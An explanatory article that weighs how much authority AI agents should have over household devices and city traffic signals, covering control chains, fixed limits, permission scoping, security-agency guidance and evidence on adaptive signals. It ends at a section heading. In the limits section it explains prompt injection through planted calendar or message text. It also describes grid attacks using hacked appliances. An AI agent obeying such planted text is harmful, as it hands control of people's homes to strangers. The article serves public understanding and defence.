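# How much authority AI systems should have over household devices and city infrastructure

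## How an AI system comes to control a home or a city's traffic lights

AI systems now operate equipment in homes and on streets. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software or devices. In a home, an agent can turn up a heater, dim the lights or look through a camera's recordings. In a city, several kinds of software set how long traffic lights stay green. A system's authority is the set of commands it can carry out without anyone else's consent. Software that only displays the temperature has no authority, while an agent that may raise the temperature on its own but must ask before using the oven has a little.

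Householders, smart-home companies and city traffic departments all have to decide how much authority to give AI systems. Homes and cities differ in scale and in who bears the risk, since a fault in a city's traffic signals affects strangers. Those signals are part of operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as traffic lights, pumps and power lines. In both homes and cities, a command from an AI system passes through several pieces of software and hardware before it reaches the equipment, and each of them can pass it on, alter it or stop it. The system's authority therefore depends at least as much on that software and hardware as on the model itself.

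### From a spoken request to a heater

Suppose someone in a living room says, "It's cold in here," without naming a device or a temperature. An older voice assistant, which matches speech against a list of set commands, would need something closer to "set the living-room heater to 21 degrees". An agent built on a language model can work from the remark alone, but it needs to know which room the speaker means, which devices heat it and what state they are in. It then produces a structured command that names one heater and one target temperature. Shivam, in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, describes a similar case in which a user mentions to Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, that a room is too hot, and the assistant turns on the air conditioner.

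The model may stop a command by asking a question or declining, but neither safeguard is dependable, since a model that has misread the situation may also misjudge whether to ask. A permission prompt built into the agent's app is more dependable. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, asks the user's permission before it uses one of the home's functions, unless the user has chosen to always allow that function.

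The agent sends its commands to a home platform, the software that relays them to a household's connected devices. Google Home and the open-source Home Assistant are two examples. The agent and the platform communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent find and use another system's functions. The platform runs an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy between an outside service and the AI application.

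The platform can block the heater command for several reasons. The agent may lack a valid login, which requires the householder to sign in and authorise it. The householder may have left the heater off the list of devices that agents can reach, or made the connection read-only, so the agent can see the temperature but can't change anything. The company behind the platform may also forbid a type of command, as Google does with unlocking doors.

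If the command passes, the platform sends it to the heater, often through Matter, an industry standard that lets devices of different brands work together. The heater's own thermostat may reject settings above, say, 28 degrees, and an overheating cut-out disconnects the heating element when the casing gets too hot, regardless of the command. The cut-out is an example of a fixed limit, which is enforced by hardware or ordinary software outside the AI model and which the model cannot change. Some devices have no fixed limit suited to the danger. If the householder has plugged an old fan heater into a smart plug, the platform can only switch the plug on or off, and nothing in the chain can detect washing hung over the heater.

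Google tells users who write their own home automations that these are "for convenience only, not safety or security-critical use cases". This rule is hard to apply to a heater, because the same command can be a convenience for a healthy adult on a mild evening and critical to safety for a newborn in winter.

### From a detector to a green light

Traffic signals have a longer chain of control, with its own vocabulary. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a US reference for traffic engineers, defines the main terms. A movement is something a road user does at a junction, such as turning left or walking across. A phase is the unit of timing that controls one or more movements, such as all traffic going straight ahead on the main road. The cycle length is the time one complete sequence of phases takes. Green time is the number of seconds a phase shows green, and minimum green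 is the shortest time it must stay green once it has begun. A yellow interval and a red clearance interval separate conflicting phases, giving vehicles time to leave the junction before others enter.

In an invented example, a main road gets 40 seconds of green, 4 of yellow and 2 of red clearance. The side street then gets 12, 4 and 2. The cycle length is 46 + 18 = 64 seconds, and a driver who reaches the side street just as its light turns red waits 48 seconds. If software adds 15 seconds to the main road's green, the cycle grows to 79 seconds and that driver waits 63. Every second of green for one movement is a second of red for the movements that conflict with it, so a command to extend one road's green also makes conflicting traffic wait longer. The minimum green limits how far a command can shorten a road's green. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) puts it at 8 to 15 seconds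 for the side street of a typical minor junction.

The chain starts with detectors, which sense vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Cities have long used wire loops under the road and push buttons, and now add cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The detector sends the controller a request for service, which engineers term a "call". A detector can fail to send this call. Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* describes a system in Gurugram, a city near Delhi, whose cameras detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres. An official there acknowledged that heavy dust can blur the cameras' view.

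The signal controller, a computer in the roadside cabinet, operates the lights. According to FHWA, a pre-timed controller runs intervals of set length in a set order, while an actuated controller starts and extends phases in response to detectors. The controller also stops most unsuitable commands. For example, a request to end a green early has to wait until the minimum green time has passed. In coordinated operation, where several junctions keep time together, the controller can end a phase while cars are still arriving, but it cannot shorten the clearance times. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* distinguishes the settings of an individual junction, which include minimum green and yellow, from those of the coordinated group, which include cycle length, offset (the delay between one junction's green and the next) and split (each phase's share of the cycle). An outside AI system with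 access only to the group settings can therefore shift traffic around a district but cannot shorten a yellow.

The controller works at 12 or 24 volts and signals devices called load switches, which direct 120-volt current to the lamps. A load switch can fail and leave on a green light that the controller never ordered. The cabinet therefore also holds a separate device, the conflict monitor, which checks the power reaching the lamps. If it finds green on two conflicting movements, it overrides the controller and sets the junction's lights flashing, usually red, which drivers treat as a stop sign. Modern monitors also check for other improper outputs, but not for whether a permitted green is well timed. Household systems have no equivalent device. A heater's cut-out covers only that heater, and no independent hardware checks the combination of everything an agent has switched on.

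The level above the junction may be a traffic management centre, which stores the controllers' settings in a database, shows staff what the signals are doing and lets them change timings remotely. Many AI systems are connected at this level. The final level is the human operators, who may work in the centre or at the junctions. Gurugram links its signals to a command centre, but police at the junctions can switch off the automatic timing at any time, and often do when water covers the road or queues build up. An assistant commissioner of police told Hindustan Times that his officers follow no specific protocol when they do this.

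Equipment on an emergency vehicle, or the dispatch system that sent the vehicle, can request a green light from the signal controller. The controller ends conflicting greens with the usual yellow and red clearance, then holds a green for the vehicle's approach. Buses can send a weaker request, which may lengthen a green or bring it forward. These arrangements are a useful precedent for the debate over AI authority. They let a machine's request override the normal timing without an operator, but the request can have only the effect that engineers chose in advance.

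### Three roles for AI at a junction

AI software can recommend timings to people, choose among plans that people have approved, or set the phases directly.

An AI system that recommends traffic signal timings has no authority in the sense used here, because nothing changes until an engineer accepts the suggestion. Google has offered cities such a service, Green Light, since 2023. It uses driving data from Google Maps to find poorly timed signals, and the city's engineers decide whether to change the timings.

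Ordinary software has long chosen among approved traffic-light plans. According to FHWA, most pre-timed controllers store several plans with different cycle lengths, splits and offsets for different parts of the day, and a clock switches between them. Other systems choose the plan based on traffic counts. An AI model could replace the clock and respond to events such as a football match or a burst water main. Its worst mistake would be to run a plan at the wrong time, such as the evening rush-hour plan at three in the morning. This would delay people, but the lights would still show only combinations that an engineer had already checked.

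When software sets phases directly, it determines when each green begins and ends. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first installed in Pittsburgh in 2012, continually recalculates when each green should end. Gurugram's cameras adjust green times at 111 junctions. A recent case is in Beijing's Haidian district, where a large AI model analyses traffic volumes and queues. In June, Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reported that the system was live at 19 junctions, could generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and lengthened greens by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction was congested. It did not mention anyone approving each plan, and nobody could at four plans a second. The system creates new plans each time, though from outside it looks like plan selection. The safeguard therefore has to be the limits on how far it can vary the plans.

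Controllers that learn their own policy are used mainly in research. They learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score such as total waiting time. Developers train them in simulators because no city would let one make its early errors on live traffic. *Cybersecurity of Next-Generation Traffic Signal Control With CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) studied a version in which connected vehicles report their own arrival to the signal, and found that false reports could worsen traffic flow at the junction. All three roles exist on real streets in some form, but cities have mostly not let a policy that a machine learned for itself choose the signal phases.

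### What is in use in late 2026

The largest change in homes came on 16 September, when Google opened Home MCP, which lets AI agents from other companies read and control a Google Home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) lists Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's own Antigravity among the agents that can connect. The service's reach is still small, because it is in early access for US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan and setup requires creating a Google Cloud project. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reported a Google manager's warning that connecting an agent could lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior". Home Assistant made connecting an AI easier with a feature that its 7 October release notes, *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026), announced as "Connect your AI in one click". Earlier versions had required some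 technical knowledge and patience, according to Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison*. Amazon keeps Alexa+ as the main agent in its own system and launched it in India on 16 September. Samsung is adding AI functions across its appliances and its SmartThings platform, and Apple is adding descriptions of camera recordings to its Home app.

Household robots are further behind. The ones that home platforms commonly control are vacuum cleaners, which Matter has covered since 2023, and an agent's commands to them are simple ones such as "start", "stop" or "clean the kitchen". In October 2025 the US-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, NEO, which company staff would be able to steer remotely through chores it had not yet learned. A robot with hands weakens any limit based on a list of devices, because the robot can turn a knob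 that no platform controls.

Beijing and Gurugram run the systems described above. In July, Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) called the Haidian scheme the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control. Nashville has used lidar with AI software since a 2023 pilot at eight sites and is now expanding it. Blu Radio's *Semáforos tendrán inteligencia artificial para combatir los trancones y prevenir accidentes* reported that the system can give a slow pedestrian extra time to cross and hold a red longer when a speeding car approaches. Other cities are still at the planning stage. In Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026), an official said Dubai expects to finish connecting all its signals to one management centre early in 2027, after which AI is to adjust their timing. Observator News' *Oraşul de la noi în care semafoarele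 vor fi controlate cu AI* reported that Bucharest plans to install AI-controlled lights at 92 junctions and crossings over 14 months, with priority for buses and trolleybuses.

### Limits and the people who set them

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI agent reads, such as a message or a calendar entry, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model takes in the user's request and the material as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An agent that only summarises a calendar can produce a bad summary as a result, but if it also controls the heater and the blinds, whoever wrote the calendar entry may be able to operate them. The US National Security Agency named prompt injection as a primary concern in guidance on MCP in June, according to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*, a newsletter. The false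 vehicle reports that Stern and Kiani studied are a related problem, but there the attacker corrupts a measurement and the software then works as designed.

Permission scoping means limiting an agent to named devices, commands, value ranges, times and purposes. A well-scoped permission for the cold living room might let the agent set one heater between 17 and 22 degrees from six in the morning until eleven at night. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the permissions its current task needs, so an agent asked to warm a room should have no access to the cameras. Current products start with broader access. An agent connected to Home MCP can reach every device in the home and the home's event history, as Constantin notes, and Home Assistant opens all its sets of functions to a newly connected agent unless the owner changes the settings.

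People can control such a system through foresight before they give it authority and through oversight while it runs. Human foresight means thinking through what a command could lead to and setting limits accordingly. For example, an engineer can set a minimum green time for a traffic light, and that limit applies even when nobody is monitoring the system. Human oversight means approving, watching or stopping the system's actions as it runs, as Gurugram's traffic police do, or as a householder does by tapping "allow" on a phone. Oversight can deal with events that foresight missed, but only if someone is there, is paying attention and has time to act. At one Gurugram junction, Hindustan Times found that the light was often out of order and no officials were present.

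Different judgements about these safeguards lead to three positions. Those who would limit access think an AI system should get narrow, named permissions, and that people should foresee what its commands could lead to and make the consequential decisions themselves. Those who favour broad authority think AI systems can run homes and junctions better than fixed schedules and busy people do, so withholding any permission sacrifices some comfort, energy, time or safety. Those who would widen authority in stages think a system should start with little and gain more, one task at a time, as its record in real use justifies it.

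## The case for limiting access and keeping human foresight

People who want to limit access would still let AI systems make small adjustments on their own. A household agent might dim the lights and change the heating by a few degrees, but it would have to ask before turning on the oven and would have no access to the front-door lock. A traffic system might lengthen a green light by a few seconds but could never change the timing of a yellow light.

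Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the general case for limiting AI agents' control in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, gathered statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research, then sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people increase "the more control a user cedes". They expect more autonomy to bring both gains and risks for some values, including efficiency, but to increase the risks to safety, privacy and security. They didn't count accidents, so they can argue that risk rises with autonomy but not by how much.

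In their paper, Mitchell and colleagues rank agents on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between two branches of a program. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what settings, and at the fourth, it decides whether to carry on with another step. At the top, it writes new code and runs it. They reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can do this beyond any constraints set in advance, and they think nobody should build such systems. An agent that turns up a heater through Google Home's listed functions is a level or two below the top, so it falls outside that category. An agent that could write and run any script on the household's computer would be at the top, even if its owner used it only for the lights.

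The case for narrow access in homes and streets rests on four premises. Some physical actions are irreversible. Each device an agent gains control of multiplies the combinations that nobody has checked. One model serving many homes or junctions can fail in all of them at once. The people it harms may never have agreed to the risk. Even if all four are true, they do not justify the limits on their own, because people also leave ovens on and mistime traffic lights. The limits must also prevent more harm than they cause by holding back a useful system.

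### Actions nobody can undo

Reversing a command restores a device's setting but does not undo the harm already done. If an agent files an email in the wrong folder, its owner can move it back, but if it unlocks the front door at two in the morning, locking it again a minute later will not return a stolen laptop. The harm also depends largely on how long the wrong setting lasts. Turning off a heater for ten minutes in January makes no difference, but leaving it off for a week in an empty house can let a pipe freeze and burst.

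Mitchell and colleagues cite an extreme case from 1980, when computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people found the error only by checking different warning systems against each other. The case supports keeping a person between a computer's conclusion and an irreversible act, but the people involved also had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A householder on a train who is asked by message whether to turn on the oven may have neither.

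Failing to act can also cause irreversible damage, as when an agent without permission to close the water valve leaves a leak running while the owner is on a plane. A ban on every command with lasting effects would therefore cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent. It makes more sense to let the agent close the valve, turn off the oven or lock the door without asking, but require approval for the opposite commands. Someone still has to consider each device separately. Switching off a smart plug is usually safe, but not if it powers an oxygen concentrator, and a locked door can trap anyone who can't find the key during a fire.

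### Combinations nobody has checked

Ten devices that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. No householder checks them all, and some are dangerous even when every device is working properly. For example, a powerful kitchen extractor fan and a fire in a well-built fireplace are each harmless alone, but together they can be deadly in a tightly sealed house, because the fan lowers the indoor air pressure and can pull carbon monoxide back down the chimney. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of hazard when they write that "seemingly safe individual operations could combine in harmful ways".

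The danger is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, since nearly all of the million combinations are harmless. The hall lamp, for example, doesn't affect the chimney. Households without any AI live with the same combinations and rarely come to harm, but people mostly repeat a few familiar routines. An agent pursuing a goal, such as clearing a smell from the kitchen, may use a combination that no one in the house has ever tried, while everyone is asleep. One automation can also set off another, and a householder who checks each one separately may miss this.

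A single rule can exclude many combinations. Twenty devices that can each be on or off allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a rule that the fan must never run while the fire is lit removes a quarter of them, or 262,144. The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet works on the same principle. But a rule protects only against the dangers its author thought of, and few people know that running a fan while a fire is lit can be dangerous. The growth in combinations is therefore a good reason to keep the number of hazardous devices small and to write fixed rules for them, though not to keep an agent away from the lamps.

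### One fault in many places

Suppose that 10,000 homes each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a heating fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about ten homes will have one on a typical day, and repair firms can cope. Now suppose that one AI model runs the heating in all of them, and any fault it has affects every home at once. The average is still ten faults a day, but all 10,000 happen on the same day, about once every thousand days. The average error rate does not show this difference, which would matter even if the model made no more mistakes than the householders did.

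Many appliances acting together can destabilize an electricity grid. Operators must keep generation and demand in balance from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the supply falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Automatic controls then raise the generators' output. If the frequency falls too far before the controls can respond, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators plan for each hour by forecasting demand, assuming that customers as a group will behave much as they did before under similar conditions. These forecasts work partly because households turn on their heaters at different times.

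As an illustration, 100,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts each draw 200 megawatts. If an AI model misread a weather warning and switched them all on at once, the grid would have to find that power immediately. (If half were already running, the jump would be 100 megawatts.)

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker using hacked appliances to cause jumps of this kind. In a small model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. They estimated that this would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. At their figure of 1 kilowatt per air conditioner, that is 90 megawatts, which means the whole modelled grid was carrying only about 300 megawatts. Their more alarming result came from a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, where a rise of just 1% led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load.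 The frequency recovered, but the extra current overloaded some lines, and as those failed, others had to carry their share. The rise would have taken about 210,000 air conditioners, or 210 megawatts, which is close to the load from the 100,000 heaters in the illustration.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations left out much of the equipment that protects a real grid. When the frequency falls, one protection automatically cuts off selected groups of customers, sparing places such as hospitals, before the generators disconnect. Overloaded lines also disconnect only after a delay that depends on the size of the overload. When Huang and colleagues added these protections to a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses, the points where lines meet, the earlier attacks caused no blackout. The most powerful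 attacks they tried, which assumed control of more than 8 million air conditioners, could split the grid into separate islands or trigger the controlled power cuts, but a blackout of the whole system remained very difficult to cause.

Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, one of whom had co-written the reply, found in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) that the protections may not be enough against an attacker who knows more about the state of the grid. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes that operators set the generators' output in advance so that a sudden change in demand either overloads no line or causes overloads they can quickly clear.

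Huang and colleagues are the better guide to an accidental fault in a household AI, because such a fault would not be aimed at the grid's weakest point. At 1 kilowatt each, 8 million air conditioners draw 8,000 megawatts, forty times as much as the 100,000 heaters. A single bad command to those heaters would therefore be unlikely to black out a large, well-protected grid. It might still overload equipment on local networks, which neither Soltan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues modelled in detail. The remedy is simple if someone plans for it beforehand. A home platform could delay each heater by a random interval of up to half an hour, which would spread the 200 megawatts out to less than 7 megawatts a minute, but the delay would have to be built in as a fixed limit.

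Ordinary software poses the same risks. A faulty update to thermostat software, for example, could switch on the same heaters. A shared model has the advantage that its developer can correct a fault everywhere at once, but only after someone notices it. If a model chose bad timings for a district's traffic signals, it could cause long queues at every junction, but the safeguards in each signal cabinet would still work.

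### People who never agreed

An owner who connects an agent to her oven accepts some risk in return for convenience, but her children and the neighbours upstairs, who would also be in danger from a fire, have not agreed to it. A tenant may have a system that the landlord chose. On the street hardly anyone has a choice, because pedestrians can't choose which traffic lights they use. Mitchell and colleagues discuss consent mainly in relation to data, and give the example of an agent that publishes intimate details from someone's phone calls without the consent of the people involved. The problem is harder with physical danger, because the people at risk may not know that the agent exists.

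Taken too far, this premise would rule out almost everything. Nobody asked pedestrians to approve the signal timings an engineer chose in 1995, and everyone in a city bears risks from other people's driving. If a city needed every resident's agreement to change its signals, it could not keep the old ones either, since they also put people at risk. For public systems, people can reasonably demand at most that an accountable body make the decision, publish its reasons and answer for the result.

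Lack of consent is therefore not an objection specific to AI, but it does affect who may grant the authority. A householder can reasonably accept a 1% chance of a ruined dinner on her own behalf, but a small chance of a fire in a block of flats is not hers alone to accept. The same goes for a company that sets the default permissions for millions of homes. Those who take this premise seriously would let owners decide when only the owners are at risk, and would want building rules, product standards or a public authority to set the limits when strangers are at risk too.

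### What the security agencies advise

Government security agencies have reached similar conclusions about infrastructure. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners included the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. They include systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic among those that can harm people, so their advice applies directly to traffic lights. It has four principles:

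1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff so that they can check its output and still run the equipment without it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and with tests on separate equipment before the system goes live.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations.

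CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where "safety" means physical safety. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. The warning does not rule out all use of language models in infrastructure. The agencies describe them as typically working on the business side of an organisation, potentially with data exported from the control network. They are less concerned about small predictive models, and note that some modern controllers already run these for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state.

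It can be hard to tell which decisions are about safety. The large model in Beijing's Haidian district lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds. A longer green for cars makes pedestrians wait longer, and some will lose patience and cross on red. Yet an engineer could call the change a decision about congestion if the minimum green and clearance times stay fixed. A city that followed the agencies' advice would need someone to decide in advance how long a pedestrian may have to wait, and to set that limit in the controller.

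The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on equipment operating correctly. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, with owners setting the performance thresholds for switching back. A traffic department, for example, could return to the clock-driven plans whenever queues passed a certain length. The police in Gurugram have a manual fallback but no agreed rule for using it.

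This guidance is voluntary and represents expert judgement. The agencies report no trial comparing AI control with the alternatives, and they were not writing for households. The guidance supports limiting access mainly by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to connect a system. NSA (2025), in announcing it, summarised one of its points as integrating AI only when there are clear benefits that outweigh the risks. Under that rule, a city can refuse a system authority without first proving that it is dangerous.

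The agencies have since issued guidance on AI agents. On 30 April 2026 NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as increasingly operating across critical infrastructure and defence. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, the risks the agencies list include giving an agent more access than its task needs and failures that cascade from one connected component to another. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they advise against granting agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and recommend ideally using them only for low-risk tasks. They also advise organisations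 to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

That last recommendation applies only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and the agencies also recommend deploying agents incrementally. People who want to widen authority in stages could accept both recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues go further and think humans should always keep some control, however capable the systems become. Supporters of narrow access therefore disagree about whether it is a temporary precaution or a permanent rule, and a decade of good results would persuade only some of them to widen it.

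The agencies are also preparing in case the limits fail. In October 2026, CISA, NSA and the US standards institute NIST set out ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

### What it costs to ask first

Suppose a household AI agent carries out 40 actions a day, or 14,600 a year. If 2% of them involve hazardous devices such as the oven, a heater or the door lock, that makes 292 hazardous actions a year. If 1% of all actions are wrong, and the error rate is the same for hazardous actions, the expected number of hazardous errors is about three a year (292 × 0.01 = 2.92).

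All of these figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the error rate. At 0.1% the household would expect one hazardous error in about three and a half years, and at 5% more than one a month. Not every error would cause an accident. Turning on an empty oven usually only wastes electricity, and an overheating cut-out will prevent some of the remaining accidents. But across 100,000 such homes, three errors a year become almost 300,000, and a few of those will happen with a tea towel on the hob or a toddler in the kitchen.

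If the agent has to ask before every hazardous action, the owner gets 292 requests a year, or five or six a week. Answering them at ten seconds each takes about 49 minutes a year. The agent performs the other 14,308 actions without asking, so the household keeps most of the convenience. If it had to ask about every action, the owner would get 40 requests a day, and nobody would read that many for long.

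The approvals prevent errors only if the owner checks the requests carefully. With these numbers, 99 of every 100 requests are for a correct command, so she learns that the answer is nearly always yes. If she still catches nine errors in ten, the three a year fall to about 0.3, but if she taps "allow" without looking, all three remain and the 49 minutes are wasted.

An owner can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding some cases in advance. Suppose 200 of the 292 hazardous actions turn off an appliance or lock a door, and she has checked that these are safe in her home at any hour. She can give them standing permission. That leaves 92 requests a year, fewer than two a week, each for a command that could start a fire or let in a stranger. She could also block the oven from starting while the house is empty, a rule that requires no approval requests and works even when she isn't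 paying attention.

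## The case for giving AI systems broad authority

An agent's hazardous errors should be compared with the ones people make themselves, such as leaving the oven on or going to bed with the door unlocked. Suppose people make six such errors a year in the household whose agent takes 292 hazardous actions, and that an agent free to act would correct five of them. If the agent also makes three errors of its own, the yearly total falls from six to four. On these invented figures, the agent reduces the total as long as it gets fewer than five of its 292 hazardous actions wrong, or about 1.7%.

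Supporters of broad authority argue that people should judge an AI system against the tired householder or fixed traffic-light schedule it would replace, and that withholding a permission leads to deaths and wastes time and energy. These harms are easy to miss. When an agent unlocks a door at the wrong moment, there is an identifiable incident and victim, but nobody reports a heater that warmed an empty flat all day or a red light that held up forty cars for an empty side street.

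McKinsey's *How AI-native public infrastructure changes how cities operate* argues that cities should let AI adjust traffic signals, power routing and waste collection itself, within limits that people define beforehand. The consultancy's partners think sensors and dashboards changed little because carrying out decisions still depended on "human workflows, budget cycles, and interagency coordination". They estimate that congestion, unplanned outages and late repairs cost large cities 2 to 4% of GDP a year. Better control could recover only part of that, because software can't stop old pipes from corroding.

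### When nobody is there to ask

In a house fire at three in the morning, an agent with wide access could light the way out, stop the ventilation fan, unlock the front door and tell the fire service which bedrooms had people in them. These actions help most in combination, since a lit hallway is of little use if it leads to a locked door. If the agent had to ask permission first, the residents would be asleep and might not answer. In a Google Home household, Google's ban on unlocking doors would also prevent the agent from opening the way out, whatever other permissions the owner had set up.

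A fixed automation can do much of this without AI. It can turn on the lights and stop the fan when the smoke alarm sounds, faster and more predictably than a language model. The model helps only when something happens that whoever wrote the rule didn't expect, such as a fire between the bedrooms and the front door. It would then need good judgement in a situation it has probably never faced in that house. Supporters can answer that many households never write the rule, so their realistic alternative to the AI system is no automation.

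### What adaptive signals have achieved on the street

The need for speed is a stronger reason to give AI systems authority over junctions than the absence of a person to make decisions. In Pittsburgh's Surtrac system, each junction detects approaching traffic, calculates a timing plan and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), who developed Surtrac, report that each junction recalculates its plan as often as once a second. As in Beijing, that is too fast for a person to approve each plan, so a city that required such approval could not use this kind of control.

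The developers first tested Surtrac traffic signals at nine junctions in the East Liberty area. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) reports an overall improvement of more than 25% in travel time, speed, stops and waiting time across twelve routes. Barlow, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*, found similar improvements at nine more junctions. Carnegie Mellon University reports a 25% cut in average travel time and up to 40% less idling. All these figures come from Surtrac's developers or their university, and they compare the system with the conventional signals it replaced.

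Evaluators later switched Surtrac on and off along a Pittsburgh corridor of 23 junctions, a fairer test because it compares the same streets. They measured traffic using GPS-equipped cars and data from INRIX, a traffic-data company. The results were more uneven than a single figure of 25% suggests. Drivers made significantly fewer stops with the system on, and westbound travel times on the two main streets improved in both rush hours.

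Google's Green Light, which only recommends traffic-light timings, has also produced gains. Google (2025) claims up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions, and says engineers can apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes. *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* states in a footnote that the figure for stops comes from Google's own early data, gathered before and after tests in 2022 and 2023.

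Boston's results come from outside Google, though the city is a partner in the project. Its engineers have used Green Light's recommendations at 114 junctions since April 2024. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, an evaluation with INRIX found an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions in the second phase of the pilot, with 24% less delay at the best location. The announcement does not mention a comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings. This matters because the programme picks congestion hotspots, and delay at a junction chosen in an unusually bad month will often fall later even without retiming.

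These percentages are not directly comparable with Surtrac's, because delay is the time a driver loses at the lights, while travel time covers the whole trip. If a ten-minute trip includes four minutes of delay, cutting delay by 13.5% saves 32 seconds, and cutting travel time by 25% saves two and a half minutes. If the Surtrac developers' figure is right, real-time authority saves several times as much time as occasional recommendations. But neither result comes from a trial that compared the two methods on the same streets.

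The size of any gain also depends on the old timings. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* quotes a researcher, Liu, whose tool cut time at junctions in Birmingham, Michigan, by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30%. Liu gives those figures little weight because the town previously had fixed timings based on old traffic counts. Most of the 70 junctions in Google's early results had no adaptive control either. At that stage, Green Light also aimed only to reduce stops by private cars, so longer waits for pedestrians would not have lowered its score.

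Reports on newer schemes describe large benefits but give little detail. Beijing Daily says that average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions in Beijing's Haidian district after the AI system went live, but it does not explain who measured this or how. It says the older type of signal keeps the same timing 24 hours a day, and almost any responsive system should improve on that.

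In England's Tees Valley, an AI system predicts congestion with a virtual copy of the road network and adjusts the traffic lights automatically. The local authorities say it saved drivers about 5,000 hours of waiting in a year at six of the busiest sites, according to a BBC report cited in tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*. That total is smaller than it sounds, because it works out to about 2.3 hours per site per day. If 20,000 vehicles pass each site daily, which is an assumed figure, the average driver gains less than half a second. Drivers in the worst queues may gain much more, and the authorities also claim that the system cut congestion by up to 50% at key junctions.

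Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* that adaptive signals in China's 100 most congested cities would shorten trips by 11% at peak hours and 8% at other times. A 30-minute rush-hour trip would be a little over three minutes shorter. Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025) gives the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions as more than 31 million tonnes and notes that the city-wide figures come from simulations.

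None of the evidence here shows that withholding authority from traffic software leads to more deaths. Faster traffic is not necessarily safer, and evidence on crashes is harder to collect because crashes at any one junction are rare. *Effect of signal timing on vehicles’ near misses at intersections* cites an earlier study by Guo and Wang of more than 170 junctions in Florida, where adaptive junctions had fewer crashes than isolated ones. That result is encouraging, but the study relied on signal timing sheets because real traffic data were not available.

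### Language models that set the lights

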